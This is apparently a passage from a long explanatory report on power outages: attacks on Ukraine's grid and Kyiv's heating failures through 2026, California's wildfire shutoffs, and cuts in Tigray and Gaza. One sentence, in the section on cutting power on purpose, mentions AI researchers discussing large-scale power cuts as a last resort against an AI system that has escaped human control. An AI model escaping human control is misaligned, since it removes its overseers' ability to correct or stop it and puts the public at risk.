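Long power cuts disrupted water supplies mainly because most utilities had too little backup power and residents on upper floors depend on electric pumps in their buildings. In Mykolaiv, attacks in 2022 had already ruined the drinking water supply, so residents fetched water from public pump rooms. In 2024 the power cuts stopped those pumps too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated for the mission that the attacks put 3.7 million people at risk of drinking contaminated water. Most sewage systems were unprepared for a blackout of more than three days.

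Heating was the biggest worry for the coming winter. Nearly 95 percent of Kyiv's residents rely on district heating, and many of the plants that Russia attacked produce heat as well as electricity. One town of almost 20,000 people got all its heat and hot water from a nearby thermal plant and had no alternative if missiles hit the plant again. Officials in a second town, with more than 10,000 people, said the town would have to evacuate if they could not find other heaters before winter.

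Hospitals had generators, but these were expensive to run and did not power everything. Some used 700 litres of fuel a day. After an attack on a plant in Dnipro, one district hospital had no electricity for three days and had to move its patients elsewhere. Generators often could not run the lifts. One older woman who had trouble walking waited hours for planned surgery because the operating ward was on the third floor.

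Without working lifts, many older and disabled people could not leave their flats during power cuts, and social workers had to carry food and water up the stairs to them. One person told the mission that they felt "like prisoners". A care home for older people in Mykolaiv went 20 hours without electricity, which made it hard to cook, wash residents and keep medicines cold.

About 1.7 million children were studying online at least part of the time because of the war. Teachers in Kharkiv repeated lessons for pupils on different outage schedules or left them to watch recordings. UNICEF estimated that children lost between 78 million and 311 million hours of study a month to power cuts. Divided among the online pupils, that is 46 to 183 hours each. The upper figure exceeds the hours in a full school timetable, so it must either include other pupils or be too high.

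In July, the UN refugee agency and its partners interviewed people leaving Ukraine, and 49 percent said they were going because of problems with electricity, water or heating. Most intended to come back. The National Bank raised its forecast of net emigration for 2024 from 200,000 to 400,000 people, citing the damage to the energy system as one reason.

The mission's interviews are good evidence of how a power shortage harms people, but not of how common each kind of harm was. The mission wrote that data were limited and that researchers would need years to measure the effects on health. It has no estimate of excess deaths like those for Puerto Rico.

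### Electricity from abroad

Electricity imports had made little difference in the first winter, but in 2024 they rose more than fivefold to 4.4 million megawatt-hours, as the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's electricity imports increased more than fivefold in 2024* reported. That was still only about 5 percent of the country's annual consumption. The imports cost $669 million, or about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine spends about $670M on electricity imports in 2024*.

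European operators limit the flow of power into Ukraine and Moldova to protect their own grids. The limit was 1.7 gigawatts in the summer of 2024 and rose to 2.1 gigawatts in December for the winter. Neighbouring operators could send a few hundred megawatts more for a few hours in an emergency. Imports were highest in June 2024, when they averaged about 1.2 gigawatts. Ukraine used nearly all the available capacity at the evening peak and less when demand was low or European power was expensive.

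Raising the limit further would require new power lines, because the networks on both sides of the border are congested. Ukraine also has trouble moving imported power from the west to the east, where the shortage is worst. According to Sicheneder and Mikhnych, Russia's strike of 13 December 2024 also targeted equipment that Ukraine uses to trade electricity with its European neighbours.

### Second-hand parts and small generators

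New parts would have taken a year to arrive, so Ukrainian companies looked for old ones. Several countries in central and eastern Europe had closed thermal plants with equipment similar to Ukraine's. Lithuania, for example, donated a disused plant in Vilnius, which workers took apart and shipped to Ukraine. Engineers still have to adapt repurposed parts, and the IEA warns that they tend to wear out faster. The agency also found that donors often paid for equipment but not for its delivery or installation. Nobody seems to have published how much of the restored capacity depended on second-hand parts.

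The government also encouraged distributed generation. Small gas units of 5 to 40 megawatts are harder to find and destroy than a large plant, and losing one matters much less. Companies, councils and households installed solar panels and batteries as well.

By the end of 2024 Ukraine had connected 967 megawatts of distributed generation, including 835 that year, according to UNN's *2024 was the most difficult year for Ukraine's power system*. Private owners had built more than three quarters of the 2024 total. But Brekht said in 2025 that he could see only a little over 200 megawatts of new gas generation working in the electricity market, and that many finished units were still not connected to the grid. Some of the rest presumably supplied only its owners, which still helped by reducing demand on the grid.

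Ukraine added another 800 megawatts of solar panels in 2024, nearly 90 percent of them for the owners' own use. Solar panels produce most in summer and around midday, so they contribute very little to a winter evening peak unless they charge batteries. In September 2025 DTEK opened six battery sites with a combined output of 200 megawatts. They can power 600,000 homes for two hours, which is long enough to cover part of the evening peak but not a long outage.

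Even at full output, the new gas engines together would have replaced less than a tenth of the 9 gigawatts lost in spring 2024. The IEA estimated that rebuilding the system with small gas units alone would cost $12.8 billion upfront. A mix with more wind, solar and batteries would cost $15.5 billion to $23 billion upfront but about 6 percent less to run each year, because Ukraine would need less imported power and fuel.

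Meanwhile the country relied on nine nuclear reactors, which supplied roughly half of its electricity. Russia did not strike these plants directly. Reactors are poorly suited to adjusting their output as demand changes through the day, as the thermal and hydroelectric plants had done, so shortages were worst at the morning and evening peaks. Relying on reactors also left roughly half of Ukraine's supply dependent on the few substations that connect them to the grid.

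### Why the winter was easier than forecast

The IEA expected demand to peak at 18.5 gigawatts in the winter of 2024–2025, with a shortage of up to 6 gigawatts. Experts told the UN mission that people might be without power for 4 to 18 hours a day that winter.

The Kennan Institute, a US research centre, counted 13 large Russian attacks on the energy system in 2024, compared with 11 in 2022 and five in 2023. Power cuts to households resumed in November and were in force for 36 percent of December. There were none in the first half of January 2025, and later cuts were mostly regional or applied to industry.

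Mild weather helped a great deal to reduce demand, which peaked at 16.5 gigawatts. This was 2 gigawatts below the IEA's forecast and removed a third of the feared shortage. Factories also used less power than usual in December and January.

The rest of the improvement came from supply, mainly from repaired thermal and hydroelectric plants and from reactors that ran reliably. Imports were a useful reserve but never covered more than 8 percent of demand at peak hours, and Ukraine often imported less than the 2.1-gigawatt limit. More air defence and new concrete shelters around transformers probably prevented some damage, though no one can say how much.

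Repairs could restore several gigawatts within a year, but a colder winter could have used up most of the gain. Russia also attacked Ukraine's gas facilities, shutting down about 40 percent of the country's gas production in early 2025. Gas provides most of the fuel for district heating.

A pause in strikes on energy sites in spring 2025 gave crews more time for repairs. From June to September 2025, Ukraine exported more electricity than it imported, a year after its worst summer shortage.

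### The repair bill and the lost output

The latest joint assessment by the World Bank (2026), the UN, the EU and Ukraine's government covers the war up to the end of 2025. Its three figures for the energy sector include gas, oil, coal mines and district heating as well as electricity.

| Measure | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Destroyed and damaged equipment, at prices from before February 2022 | $24.8 billion |
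| Losses | Lost revenue and extra operating costs since the invasion, plus a forecast to mid-2027 | $88.2 billion |
| Needs | Repair and rebuilding over ten years, to a higher standard and at current prices | $90.6 billion |

The needs figure is the closest of the three to a repair bill, and it is not the sum of the other two. It is more than three times the damage figure because it allows for inflation and includes the cost of a more modern, better protected system. It equals nearly half of Ukraine's annual economic output.

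Power plants account for $14.2 billion of the damage, high-voltage transmission for $2.3 billion and local distribution for $0.7 billion. Much of the increase came in 2024, when damage to the energy sector rose by 93 percent, according to Ukrinform's *The cost of Ukraine's recovery and reconstruction is preliminary estimated to exceed*. Repair cost is a poor guide to how many people lose power. Damage to the network caused most of the power cuts in the winter of 2022–2023 but accounts for less than a fifth of the electricity system's repair cost.

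The $88.2 billion in losses is also a poor measure of what the blackouts cost Ukraine. It covers only the energy sector, and part of it reflects lower demand after people fled and factories closed. The World Bank separately estimates lost output in commerce and industry at $232.9 billion, but that total combines the effects of power cuts, air raids, blocked exports and weak demand, and the assessment gives no separate figure for power cuts.

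## Ukraine, late 2025 to December 2026: cities without heat and water

After a fairly quiet summer, Russia resumed heavy attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2025. In earlier winters it had paused between the biggest strikes, but this time it kept going. By mid-January 2026 Kyiv had about half the electricity it needed, and nearly half of its blocks of flats had lost their heating in severe frost.

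Part of the cause was the loss of power plants since 2024. But Kyiv also had trouble using the electricity that the rest of the country could still send it.

### How Kyiv's power ring broke

A ring of substations, power plants and high-voltage lines distributes electricity among Kyiv's districts. Power can normally reach each substation from two directions, so every district can still get electricity if one section of the ring fails. If a second section fails, the districts between the two breaks lose their supply, and the remaining lines have to carry more than usual.

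Strikes on 9 and 13 January damaged both substations and power plants. The energy analyst Yurii Korolchuk said in Euromaidan Press' *Russia breaks Kyiv’s energy ring as capital faces worst energy crisis* (2026) that the ring was "substantially disrupted". A district whose own substation was wrecked stayed dark even when other parts of the city had electricity, and crews had to rebuild equipment before they could reconnect the district.

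People in the city had electricity for about a quarter of the day on the left (eastern) bank of the Dnipro and half the day on the right. According to *Blankets, batteries, fires* (Rzheutska, 2026), the prime minister told parliament that left-bank residents had power for three or four hours and then none for nine or ten. On the right bank, it was on for five hours and off for five. Some places outside the city had no power for two or three days.

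Damage to Kyiv's combined heat and power plants made both shortages worse. These plants generate electricity inside the city and use the leftover heat to warm water for district heating. Without them, Kyiv lost a source of hot water and needed more power from outside, which had to come through the damaged substations. By mid-January about 140 boiler houses, which produce only heat, were running on generators.

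### Why crews drained the radiators

On 14 January a senior city official, Petro Panteleiev, said crews had shut down the heating in 6,000 buildings and drained the pipes in temperatures of −10°C or colder. He said this had never happened before in the history of district heating.

Draining the radiators in a hard frost protects the building. If hot water stops circulating, it cools within hours, and pipes in basements, stairwells and attics can freeze first. Water expands by about 9 percent as it freezes, enough to split pipes and radiators.

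Restoring heat to drained buildings takes time even after the supply returns, because crews have to refill the pipes, let the air out and look for leaks in one building after another. Roman Nitsovych of DiXi Group said in Kunytskyi and Sawyzkyj's *Thousands of locals have left Kyiv amid blackouts* (2026) that reconnecting everyone could take one to two weeks. Where pipes or radiators had already burst, he expected no heating until spring, and he feared that some blocks would need entirely new systems.

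### January 2026

The first big attack came overnight on 9 January. Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, urged residents to leave for a while if they could stay somewhere with its own heat and power. On 13 January another strike hit a thermal plant, and emergency power cuts spread to the whole city. President Zelensky declared a state of emergency in the energy sector the next day.

By 16 January crews had reconnected nearly all the buildings. But Klitschko said in RTÉ's *Kyiv has only half the electricity it needs following Russian strikes* (2026) that the city had only about half of the 1,700 megawatts it needed. Night temperatures had fallen to around −18°C. Klitschko closed the schools from 19 January to 1 February, and the city dimmed its street lights to a fifth of their usual brightness.

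On 20 January, a second large attack cut off heating to 5,635 buildings. Klitschko said crews had already reconnected most of them once since 9 January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Around 25% of Kyiv's residential buildings remain without heating* (2026).

| Date | Residential buildings without heating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January, after the attack | About 6,000 | Kyiv Independent |
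| 14 January | About 400 | Euromaidan Press |
| 16 January | About 100 | RTÉ |
| 20 January, after the attack | 5,635 | Kyiv Independent |
| 21 January | 4,000 | Kyiv Independent |
| 22 January | 2,600 | Kyiv Independent |

In one night, the second attack undid most of the crews' work from the previous eleven days. They reconnected more than half of the buildings within two days, but some homes had no heat or power from 9 January until at least 22 January.

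On the morning of 21 January almost 60 percent of Kyiv had no electricity. The energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, called 22 January the hardest day for the power system since the blackout of November 2022. Kyiv was still under emergency power cuts on 26 January, and the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine wrote in *Ситуація в енергосистемі на 26 січня 2026 року* (2026) that scheduled cuts would resume only once the system was stable.

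Kyiv had about 60 megawatts of emergency generators, and the city and the emergency service were adding another 21. The total was about 5 percent of what Kyiv needed, enough to keep many pumps and boilers running but far too little for people's homes. Hospitals and schools had their own generators, but a DiXi Group specialist warned that these were more likely to fail if they ran for days or weeks.

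### Living in a cold flat

Tetiana Pechonchyk, who runs a human rights organisation, wrote that her flat had been at 13 or 14°C for five days. Another resident reported 10°C. People slept in their clothes or in tents pitched indoors, and UNICEF described families stuffing soft toys against their windows to keep out the cold. A woman living on the 15th floor with a three-month-old baby had hardly any electricity, and without it she had no water. She bought a camping stove to heat water for washing the baby.

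The emergency service put up 47 heated tents as Points of Invincibility, open day and night. About 9,000 people had used them by 15 January, or one resident in 400. The city also delivered hot meals to older people living alone.

### How many people left Kyiv

Klitschko told The Times that 600,000 people had left Kyiv in January. Kyiv Independent's *Over half a million left Kyiv in January amid Russia's energy blitz* (2026) reported that his office had calculated the number from mobile phone billing data. The office told Kunytskyi and Sawyzkyj that 600,000 fewer phones than usual were in use, about one for every six residents.

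The Kyiv City Military Administration, which shares control of the city with the mayor, did not confirm the figure. Its spokeswoman, Kateryna Pop, argued that the power shortage would be less critical if that many customers had left. This objection is weak, because even if demand had fallen by a sixth, from 1,700 megawatts to about 1,400, the city would still have been some 550 megawatts short. A better reason for doubt is that phones with flat batteries or no working mast nearby might also count as missing.

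A survey gives some support to the mayor's number. Gradus' *Most Ukrainians are staying home despite blackouts* (2026) surveyed 1,000 city dwellers aged 18 to 60 through a phone app on 22 January. In Kyiv, 18 percent said they had moved temporarily because of the attacks on energy. But only some of the 1,000 lived in Kyiv, the survey excluded people over 60, and many of those who moved stayed in their own region.

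In a national poll in late January, 9 percent of respondents said they had moved because of problems with power or heating, and two thirds of them had already returned (Babel, 2026). About a third of those who moved had only gone to another home in the same town. Several hundred thousand people probably left Kyiv at some point that month, though fewer may have been away on any one day.

Leaving the city did not always improve people's conditions. One woman told Rzheutska that she stayed in the city because her country cottage had no gas and had been without electricity for five days. A family that did leave had a cottage with a gas boiler, a well and a diesel generator. Most people in the Gradus survey intended to stay, but 43 percent said they would be ready to move if conditions got worse, for example if their home fell below 10°C or they had no electricity, water or sewage service for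 more than 48 hours.

### Illness and deaths

The Red Cross warned that people without heat were at high risk of hypothermia, frostbite and respiratory illness, and that the power cuts were disrupting health care. Marta Semenyuk told Kunytskyi and Sawyzkyj that her daughter had caught bronchitis after going to a kindergarten where it was 11 to 13°C. Warnings and single cases like these do not establish how many people fell ill or died from the cold.

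Departures would also make excess deaths hard to estimate, as they did in Puerto Rico. If a sixth of the population had left, the number of deaths could look normal even if the death rate among those who stayed had risen by up to a fifth. There is also no agreed figure for how many people left.

### Was Kharkiv better prepared?

The government blamed Kyiv's leaders for preparing badly. Shmyhal praised Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city, for preparing with portable boilers and generators. A portable boiler can keep water circulating in a hospital or a group of flats when the main plant fails, so crews may not have to drain the pipes.

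Kharkiv also had some luck. Korolchuk said its power ring still worked, and that Kyiv's problem was worse partly because Kyiv had more customers and a heavier load. Even so, on 21 January Zelensky named Kharkiv and Kyiv among the places in the most difficult position, and RTÉ reported that thousands of homes in several cities, including Kharkiv, had been without electricity or heating for days. Shmyhal was also defending the government in a dispute with Kyiv's mayor. Kharkiv's preparations probably helped, but it is hard to say how much without a count of its unheated buildings.

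According to Euromaidan Press, Zhytomyr, a much smaller city west of Kyiv, had built distributed generation that survived the same attacks, and it had no citywide blackout.

Kyiv was building something similar, small plants that produce both heat and electricity, but it missed its December deadline, and only two were working by 14 January. Panteleiev said the others were late because the city was putting them inside reinforced shelters, and that unprotected plants might already have been destroyed. The programme cost 12 billion hryvnias ($290 million) and had a planned capacity of 66 megawatts, only 4 percent of what Kyiv needed. If the city had finished on time, more boiler houses and pumps could have kept running.

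### From spring repairs to the attacks of autumn

Some residents waited a long time for repairs. In *'Kyiv is not ready for this'* (Doluda, 2026), one resident said her mother's building had no heating for almost a month and a half and no hot water until summer. The city repaired some of its large combined heat and power plants. A former head of Naftogaz, the state gas company, called this a mistake and said Kyiv should have built distributed generation instead.

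New strikes caused more damage while repairs were still under way. Russia fired ballistic missiles at Kyiv from April onward, and blackouts returned to the city on 7 and 8 October (Murdoch, 2026, *Blackouts return to Kyiv as Russia prepares to freeze civilians*). In November, some residents complained that the city had still not finished repairs from earlier strikes.

By then Russia was aiming less at large thermal plants and more at the high-voltage substations that bring power into cities. It was also using new jet-powered drones that fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, too fast for many of the mobile gun crews that had shot down slower ones. NV's *Why Kyiv faces blackouts before winter starts* (2026) put the number launched in October at more than 4,000, along with about 150 ballistic missiles. Military analyst Mykhailo Zhyrokhov said air defences had once reliably stopped 80 to 90 percent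 of incoming weapons but could no longer do so.

Experts told NV that Russia had destroyed all the power generation inside Kyiv. If so, all the city's grid electricity came through the substations under attack. Repair crews were also in more danger. Volodymyr Omelchenko of the Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian research institute, said Russia would hit a site, wait for the crew to arrive and hit it again. Even when no strike followed, air raid alerts sent the crews into shelters.

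On 2 November, unstable voltage stopped trains on parts of two metro lines for several hours. The next day, Russia launched the year's largest attack on the energy system. By mid-November, more than 203,000 families in the region around Kyiv had no power and repairs were taking four days, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*. Russia had damaged ten of DTEK's sites there in one week. Only a third of Ukraine's transformers had protection against strikes, four years after Ukrenergo started building it.

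Unlike in January, Kyiv's heating and water were working normally on 2 December and electricity was the main problem, according to UNN's *В Киеве стабилизировали ситуацию с отоплением и водой, но с электричеством сложнее* (2026). Warming points were open in five districts. But on 6 December a strike cut off both power and heat in several districts, h.ua's *Атака на інфраструктуру Києва* (2026) reported. The prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, had also warned that Russia was attacking the city's water system.

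In November, Oleksandr Kharchenko, the energy researcher who had described the 2022 restart, saw no technical reason to expect the whole grid to collapse. He thought money was the bigger weakness, because Ukraine could not keep the grid running without foreign aid.

### Why the schedules stopped working

The news site Texty asked its readers in Kyiv about their power cuts between 6 and 12 November. Of the 170 who replied, two thirds said their longest outage in the past week had lasted more than 12 hours, and a quarter said it had lasted 20 hours or longer (Harasym, 2026, *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor*). These percentages may be too high for the city as a whole, because people with bad outages had more reason to reply.

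On 3 December, Дунина (2026) reported in *Киев и область без света до 20 часов* that people in some districts of Kyiv and the surrounding region had no electricity for up to 20 hours a day, and sometimes longer. When the power came on, the voltage was often too low to run household appliances.

Fifty-seven percent of Texty's respondents said the power went on and off at times that did not match the published schedule. Another 12 percent said they had no schedule.

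A rotating schedule works when the whole country is short of electricity but the local network is intact. Attacks in 2026 disrupted the schedule in two ways. If Ukrenergo suddenly orders a further reduction in load, DTEK suspends the schedule and makes emergency cuts. If a local line or transformer fails, the schedule officially continues, but the homes on that line have no power until a crew repairs it.

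Outages caused by local damage are especially hard to share fairly, because power saved by switching off one district can't reach another whose substation is broken. Harasym reported that Russia was also attacking more often and hitting smaller parts of the network, which made repair times harder to predict. In one building in the Obolon district, half the flats had power while the others sometimes waited a day or more for it.

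The lack of a reliable schedule was a hardship in itself. One respondent sometimes cut sleep to four hours to wash clothes, charge devices and fill water containers when the power came on. Doluda describes a man who parked for more than four hours outside his 86-year-old mother's building. She had broken her foot and lived on the 13th floor, so they had to wait for the lift to work.

Some shops were also running short of certain foods, because Russia had begun attacking warehouses and supermarket distribution centres. One mother of two admitted she had panicked and bought two or three times what she needed, and was storing cans, grain and water on her balcony.

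### What Ukrainians told pollsters

The best record of how Ukrainians felt about this comes from the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), which phones about 1,000 randomly chosen adults in government-held territory. In October 2022, soon after the first big strikes on the grid, it asked what Ukraine should do about the shelling of its cities. About 86 percent wanted to keep fighting even if the shelling continued, and 10 percent wanted negotiations as soon as possible, even with concessions.

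KIIS also regularly asks, "How much longer are you ready to endure the war?" Respondents can choose "as long as necessary," a year, or a few months to half a year. Re: Russia's *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable* (2026) reports that an average of 57 percent answered "as long as necessary" in the first half of 2025 and 60 percent in the second. The share was higher from 2022 to 2024.

Reports of the later results include Ukrainska Pravda's *Survey reveals Ukrainians’ expectations for when war will end* (2026), Hrychyshkina and Balachuk's *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war* (2026), *Готовность украинцев терпеть войну* and TSN's *Поменшало українців, готових терпіти війну, скільки буде треба* (2026). The figures for the latest poll come from *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* by KIIS director Grushetskyi (2026).

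| When KIIS asked | People polled | Ready to endure "as long as necessary" | In Kyiv | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November to 29 December 2025 | – | 62% | – | Ukrainska Pravda |
| 23 to 29 January 2026 | 1,003 | 65% | 72% | Babel, Re: Russia |
| Mid-February | – | 52% | – | Hrychyshkina and Balachuk |
| 1 to 8 March | 1,003 | 54% | – | Hrychyshkina and Balachuk |
| 12 to 21 September | 1,002 | 62% | 72% | *Готовность украинцев терпеть войну* |
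| October | – | 62–63% | 76% | TSN |
| 21 November to 2 December | 1,026 | 55% | 63% | Grushetskyi, TSN |

The national figures have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the sample matches the population, only about 100 people in each poll live in Kyiv, so the margin for the Kyiv figures is around 12 points.

KIIS asked about the power cuts more directly between 21 August and 10 September 2026. It told 1,003 people that Russia might try to leave Ukrainians without electricity, heat and sewage in the winter. Respondents could choose for Ukraine to keep resisting "even if some people are forced to go without" these services for a time, or to accept any Russian demands, even ones that looked like defeat. Grushetskyi (2026), in *Ukraine’s actions in the event of Russian attempts to leave Ukrainians without*, reports that 77 percent chose to keep resisting (83 percent in Kyiv) and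 12 percent chose to accept the demands.

That question probably overstates people's willingness to put up with blackouts, because its only alternative is close to surrender. It also refers to "some people" losing services, so respondents may not have pictured themselves in an unheated flat.

### Did hardship weaken resolve?

The January poll is the strongest evidence that the cold did not break people's will. KIIS was phoning people only days after the second attack on Kyiv's heating, yet the share ready to endure the war as long as necessary was higher than in 2025, and higher still in Kyiv.

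Three weeks later, however, the national figure had fallen by 13 points. KIIS thinks stalled peace talks were the main reason, since the drop was largely among people willing to give up Donetsk region in exchange for security guarantees. It also mentions the difficult energy situation. The figure followed a similar pattern in the autumn, holding steady in October as the blackouts returned, then falling to 55 percent by early December.

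Both falls came several weeks into a hard period, so hardship may take time to wear people down. Two falls are too few to be sure, especially as other bad news came at the same time as each. The share had recovered by September, after some months of warmer weather.

The latest decline came with a rise in uncertainty and does not mean that many more people want to give in. Nationally, the undecided share rose from 11–13 percent to 18 percent. In Kyiv it rose from 7 to 22 percent, while the share who would endure only a shorter period stayed at 14 percent, according to h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026). Kyiv had few respondents, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in the undecided share.

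Few people named the power cuts as their reason for wanting the war to end soon. In January, 15 percent of those not ready to endure the war, or about 5 percent of everyone polled, named problems with electricity and heating. Nearly twice as many named the danger to their families.

Most Ukrainians also thought that giving in would be worse. Re: Russia reports that 69 percent believed Russia wanted either to exterminate Ukrainians or to destroy their state and nation, and 88 percent told KIIS that the strikes on energy were meant to force them to surrender. People who believed this had little reason to give up territory in exchange for heating. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026) likewise attributes people's endurance to fear of occupation.

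The polls may somewhat overstate Ukrainians' determination. People in a country at war may give the patriotic answer, though KIIS's own experiments suggest that this has only a small effect. Some of those who doubted that Ukraine could hold out have moved abroad, where KIIS does not call them. KIIS also can't reach people whose phones are dead, who may have the worst outages.

In the poll that ended on 2 December, 9 percent said their hardship was no longer bearable, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Готових терпіти війну стільки, скільки потрібно, стало менше* (2026). In 2020, before the full-scale invasion, 34 percent said so in another institute's survey. Life was no easier in 2026, but people may have been comparing their situation with that of soldiers or of towns near the front. The two institutes may also have used different methods.

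Having an outside enemy probably did a great deal to sustain people's patience, but many Ukrainians also blamed local authorities for the outages. In a Razumkov Centre survey from early February 2026, respondents could name up to three culprits for the long interruptions. Russian troops came first, at 79 percent, but 47 percent blamed local authorities, up from 14 percent in December 2022 (Kyiv Security Forum, *About War, Peace and Energy*, 2026).

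In Venezuela, where the outages came mainly from neglect, cuts of up to 16 hours a day set off protests in several states in 2026. The comparison is only suggestive, because Ukraine is under martial law, which restricts protests, and Venezuelans had many other grievances against their government.

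## Cutting power on purpose: precedents and proposals

Operators shed load because they are short of electricity. Turning off power that the grid could have delivered is much rarer. Electricity companies in California do this to prevent wildfires. In wartime, the governments of Ethiopia and Israel have done it to enemy-held territory. Some AI researchers discuss doing it on a far larger scale, as a last resort against an AI system that has escaped human control.

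### California's wildfire shutoffs

California's power lines can start fires when strong, dry winds bring them down or blow branches onto them, but only if the lines are carrying current. Power lines caused six of the state's 20 most destructive wildfires between 2016 and 2020, according to *Beneath the smoke*, a public health paper on the Los Angeles fires of 2025.

Southern California Edison first cut power to reduce the risk of fire in October 2003, on its own initiative, leaving about 4,000 customers without electricity for 26 hours. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), later required companies to use shutoffs only as a last resort and to weigh the harm to the public against the risk of fire. The company still decides whether to cut power, as the CPUC explained in its review of the 2019 shutoffs.

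Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies most of northern California, had a strong motive to be cautious about fires that year. It was in bankruptcy, mainly because of claims from fires its equipment had started, including one in November 2018 that killed 85 people. A fire could cost the company billions of dollars, whereas its customers would bear most of the cost of an outage.

Between 2 October and 26 November 2019, California's three largest electricity companies ordered 13 shutoffs. They cut off about 2.15 million accounts, mostly homes and businesses, counting an account each time it lost power. PG&E was responsible for 90 percent of that total. Its two largest shutoffs began on 9 October, with 735,440 accounts in 35 counties, and on 26 October, with 967,700 in 30 counties. Nearly 77,000 of the 2.15 million accounts belonged to customers who needed electricity for medical reasons.

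The shutoffs ended when the wind dropped and crews had checked the lines for damage. After the shutoff of 23–25 October, crews found 26 cases of damage or other hazards, and PG&E restored power to most customers within ten hours of the weather clearing. After the last two shutoffs of the month, crews found at least 156 cases of damage, such as fallen lines, according to PG&E's *PSPS Update*. Some of these would probably have started fires if the power had been on. But PG&E had left some high-voltage lines running, and state investigators found that one of them started the Kincade Fire on 23 October, which burned about 78,000 acres (310 square kilometres).

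Most of the state still had electricity, including nearly all of San Francisco and Los Angeles, so people could usually drive to a town with open shops and working petrol pumps. PG&E opened up to 76 centres where people could charge devices and get water. More than 15,000 people used them, less than 1% of those affected. Conditions were harder in the countryside, where many homes depend on wells with electric pumps. One town council told the regulator that phones there stopped working a few hours into a shutoff. RCRC, an association of rural counties, said the loss of communications had put emergency response at risk.

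### What the shutoffs cost Californians

The best evidence of medical harm comes from *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026), which examined emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions among adults in California from 2013 to 2019. The study compared shutoffs in each patient's postal area on the day of the visit with shutoffs there on the same day of the week in the rest of the month. This removes the effect of patient traits that stay the same, such as age or smoking.

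The odds of a hospital visit for breathing problems were 6 percent higher on days with a severe shutoff. The increase was larger for people with chronic lung disease, many of whom use oxygen machines with batteries that last only three or four hours. When a shutoff coincided with moderate wildfire smoke, the odds were 16 percent higher than on days with neither. Wilner and colleagues found no increase in visits for heart or psychiatric problems.

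A 6 percent increase is small. If the affected areas were typical of the state, it would mean at most about a thousand extra visits over seven years. The study did not count deaths, and it would have missed people who coped badly at home. Its median shutoff length of 86 hours assumes that everyone on a line was without power until the whole line was back, so many outages must have been shorter.

The financial cost is less certain. Michael Wara, an energy researcher at Stanford University, estimated at the time that the shutoff of 9 October could cost up to $2.5 billion, or about $3,400 per account, nearly all of it in lost business. PG&E later gave customers $86 million in bill credits because Governor Gavin Newsom demanded $100 for each household and $250 for each small business.

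The political reaction was fast and angry. PG&E's website had failed for most of one shutoff, and over three shutoffs the company failed to warn roughly 50,000 customers, including 1,100 with registered medical needs. On 14 October, five days after the first big shutoff began, the regulator's president, Marybel Batjer, called it "an unacceptable situation that should never be repeated" (CPUC, 2019). She also told PG&E to aim to restore power within 12 hours, according to ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019). The CPUC later imposed a $106 million penalty on PG&E, but counted the $86 million in credits towards it.

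Much of this anger was about how PG&E carried out the shutoffs, and the state never banned them. In June 2021, CPUC (2021) announced that all three companies had broken its guidelines in many of the 2019 shutoffs and ordered them to improve. It also stopped them from recovering revenue they lose in future shutoffs. A year later it proposed more than $22 million in fines for the 2020 shutoffs, according to Axios' *California regulator to fine utilities $22M over power shutoffs* (2022). Companies still cut power in high winds, and did so widely in southern California in January 2025.

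### Tigray, 2020–2022

Ethiopia's federal government went to war with the leaders of Tigray, a northern region of about six million people, in November 2020. Electricity, telephones, the internet and banks there stopped working almost at once. The government blamed Tigrayan forces for damaging the lines, but damage alone does not easily explain why some services returned to the regional capital, Mekelle, after federal troops captured it, then stopped again when the troops withdrew in June 2021. A UN commission of human rights experts concluded in September 2022 that the federal government and its allies had denied Tigrayans basic services, including electricity, and obstructed aid.

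The region still got some power on and off from its Tekeze dam, and hospitals and aid agencies ran generators when they could get fuel. The second cut lasted about 17 months and ended through a peace agreement. The two sides signed it in November 2022, and the state power company reconnected Mekelle to the national grid the following month.

Researchers at Ghent University estimated that hundreds of thousands of civilians died in the war, many from hunger and lack of medical care. Nobody can say how many would have lived if the power had stayed on. Soldiers had looted hospitals, and the blockade kept out food, medicine, fuel and banknotes. Doctors at Mekelle's main hospital described patients dying for lack of insulin and dialysis supplies, shortages that electricity would not have fixed. The loss of phones and banking also made it harder to buy food and to record deaths.

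### Gaza from October 2023

Gaza was short of electricity before the war. It needed around 500 megawatts but received about 120 from Israel and usually about 60 from its one power plant, which burned diesel brought in through Israel. Households had power for roughly half the day.

On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the energy minister, Israel Katz, ordered the state electricity company to stop supplying Gaza. Two days later the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, announced a complete siege that also blocked fuel. The power plant ran out of diesel on 11 October. After that, Gaza's electricity came from solar panels and from generators running on whatever fuel remained. Israel let in some fuel from mid-November, but far less than before.

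Katz said the power would stay off until Hamas returned the hostages. Israel did not restore general supply to Gaza after later hostage releases or a ceasefire in early 2025, and still had not done so when another ceasefire began in October 2025. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Gallant and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Its judges found reasonable grounds to believe that they had deliberately deprived civilians of food, water, medicine, fuel and electricity. Israel rejects the accusation.

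As in Tigray, the effects of the power cut are hard to separate from the other effects of the war. Several premature babies died at al-Shifa hospital in November 2023 after their incubators lost power. The hospital had no power because it could not get fuel, and fighting around it kept ambulances and supplies away.

Israel reconnected a power line to a desalination plant in central Gaza in late 2024 and cut it again on 9 March 2025, during a ceasefire. Aid agencies put the plant's output at about 18,000 cubic metres of drinking water a day with the line and 2,500 on generators. Nobody had bombed the plant that week, so nearly all of this loss came from the lack of power. A fuel blockade made the loss worse, because generators could otherwise have replaced more of the lost power.

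### Cutting off voters and cutting off enemies

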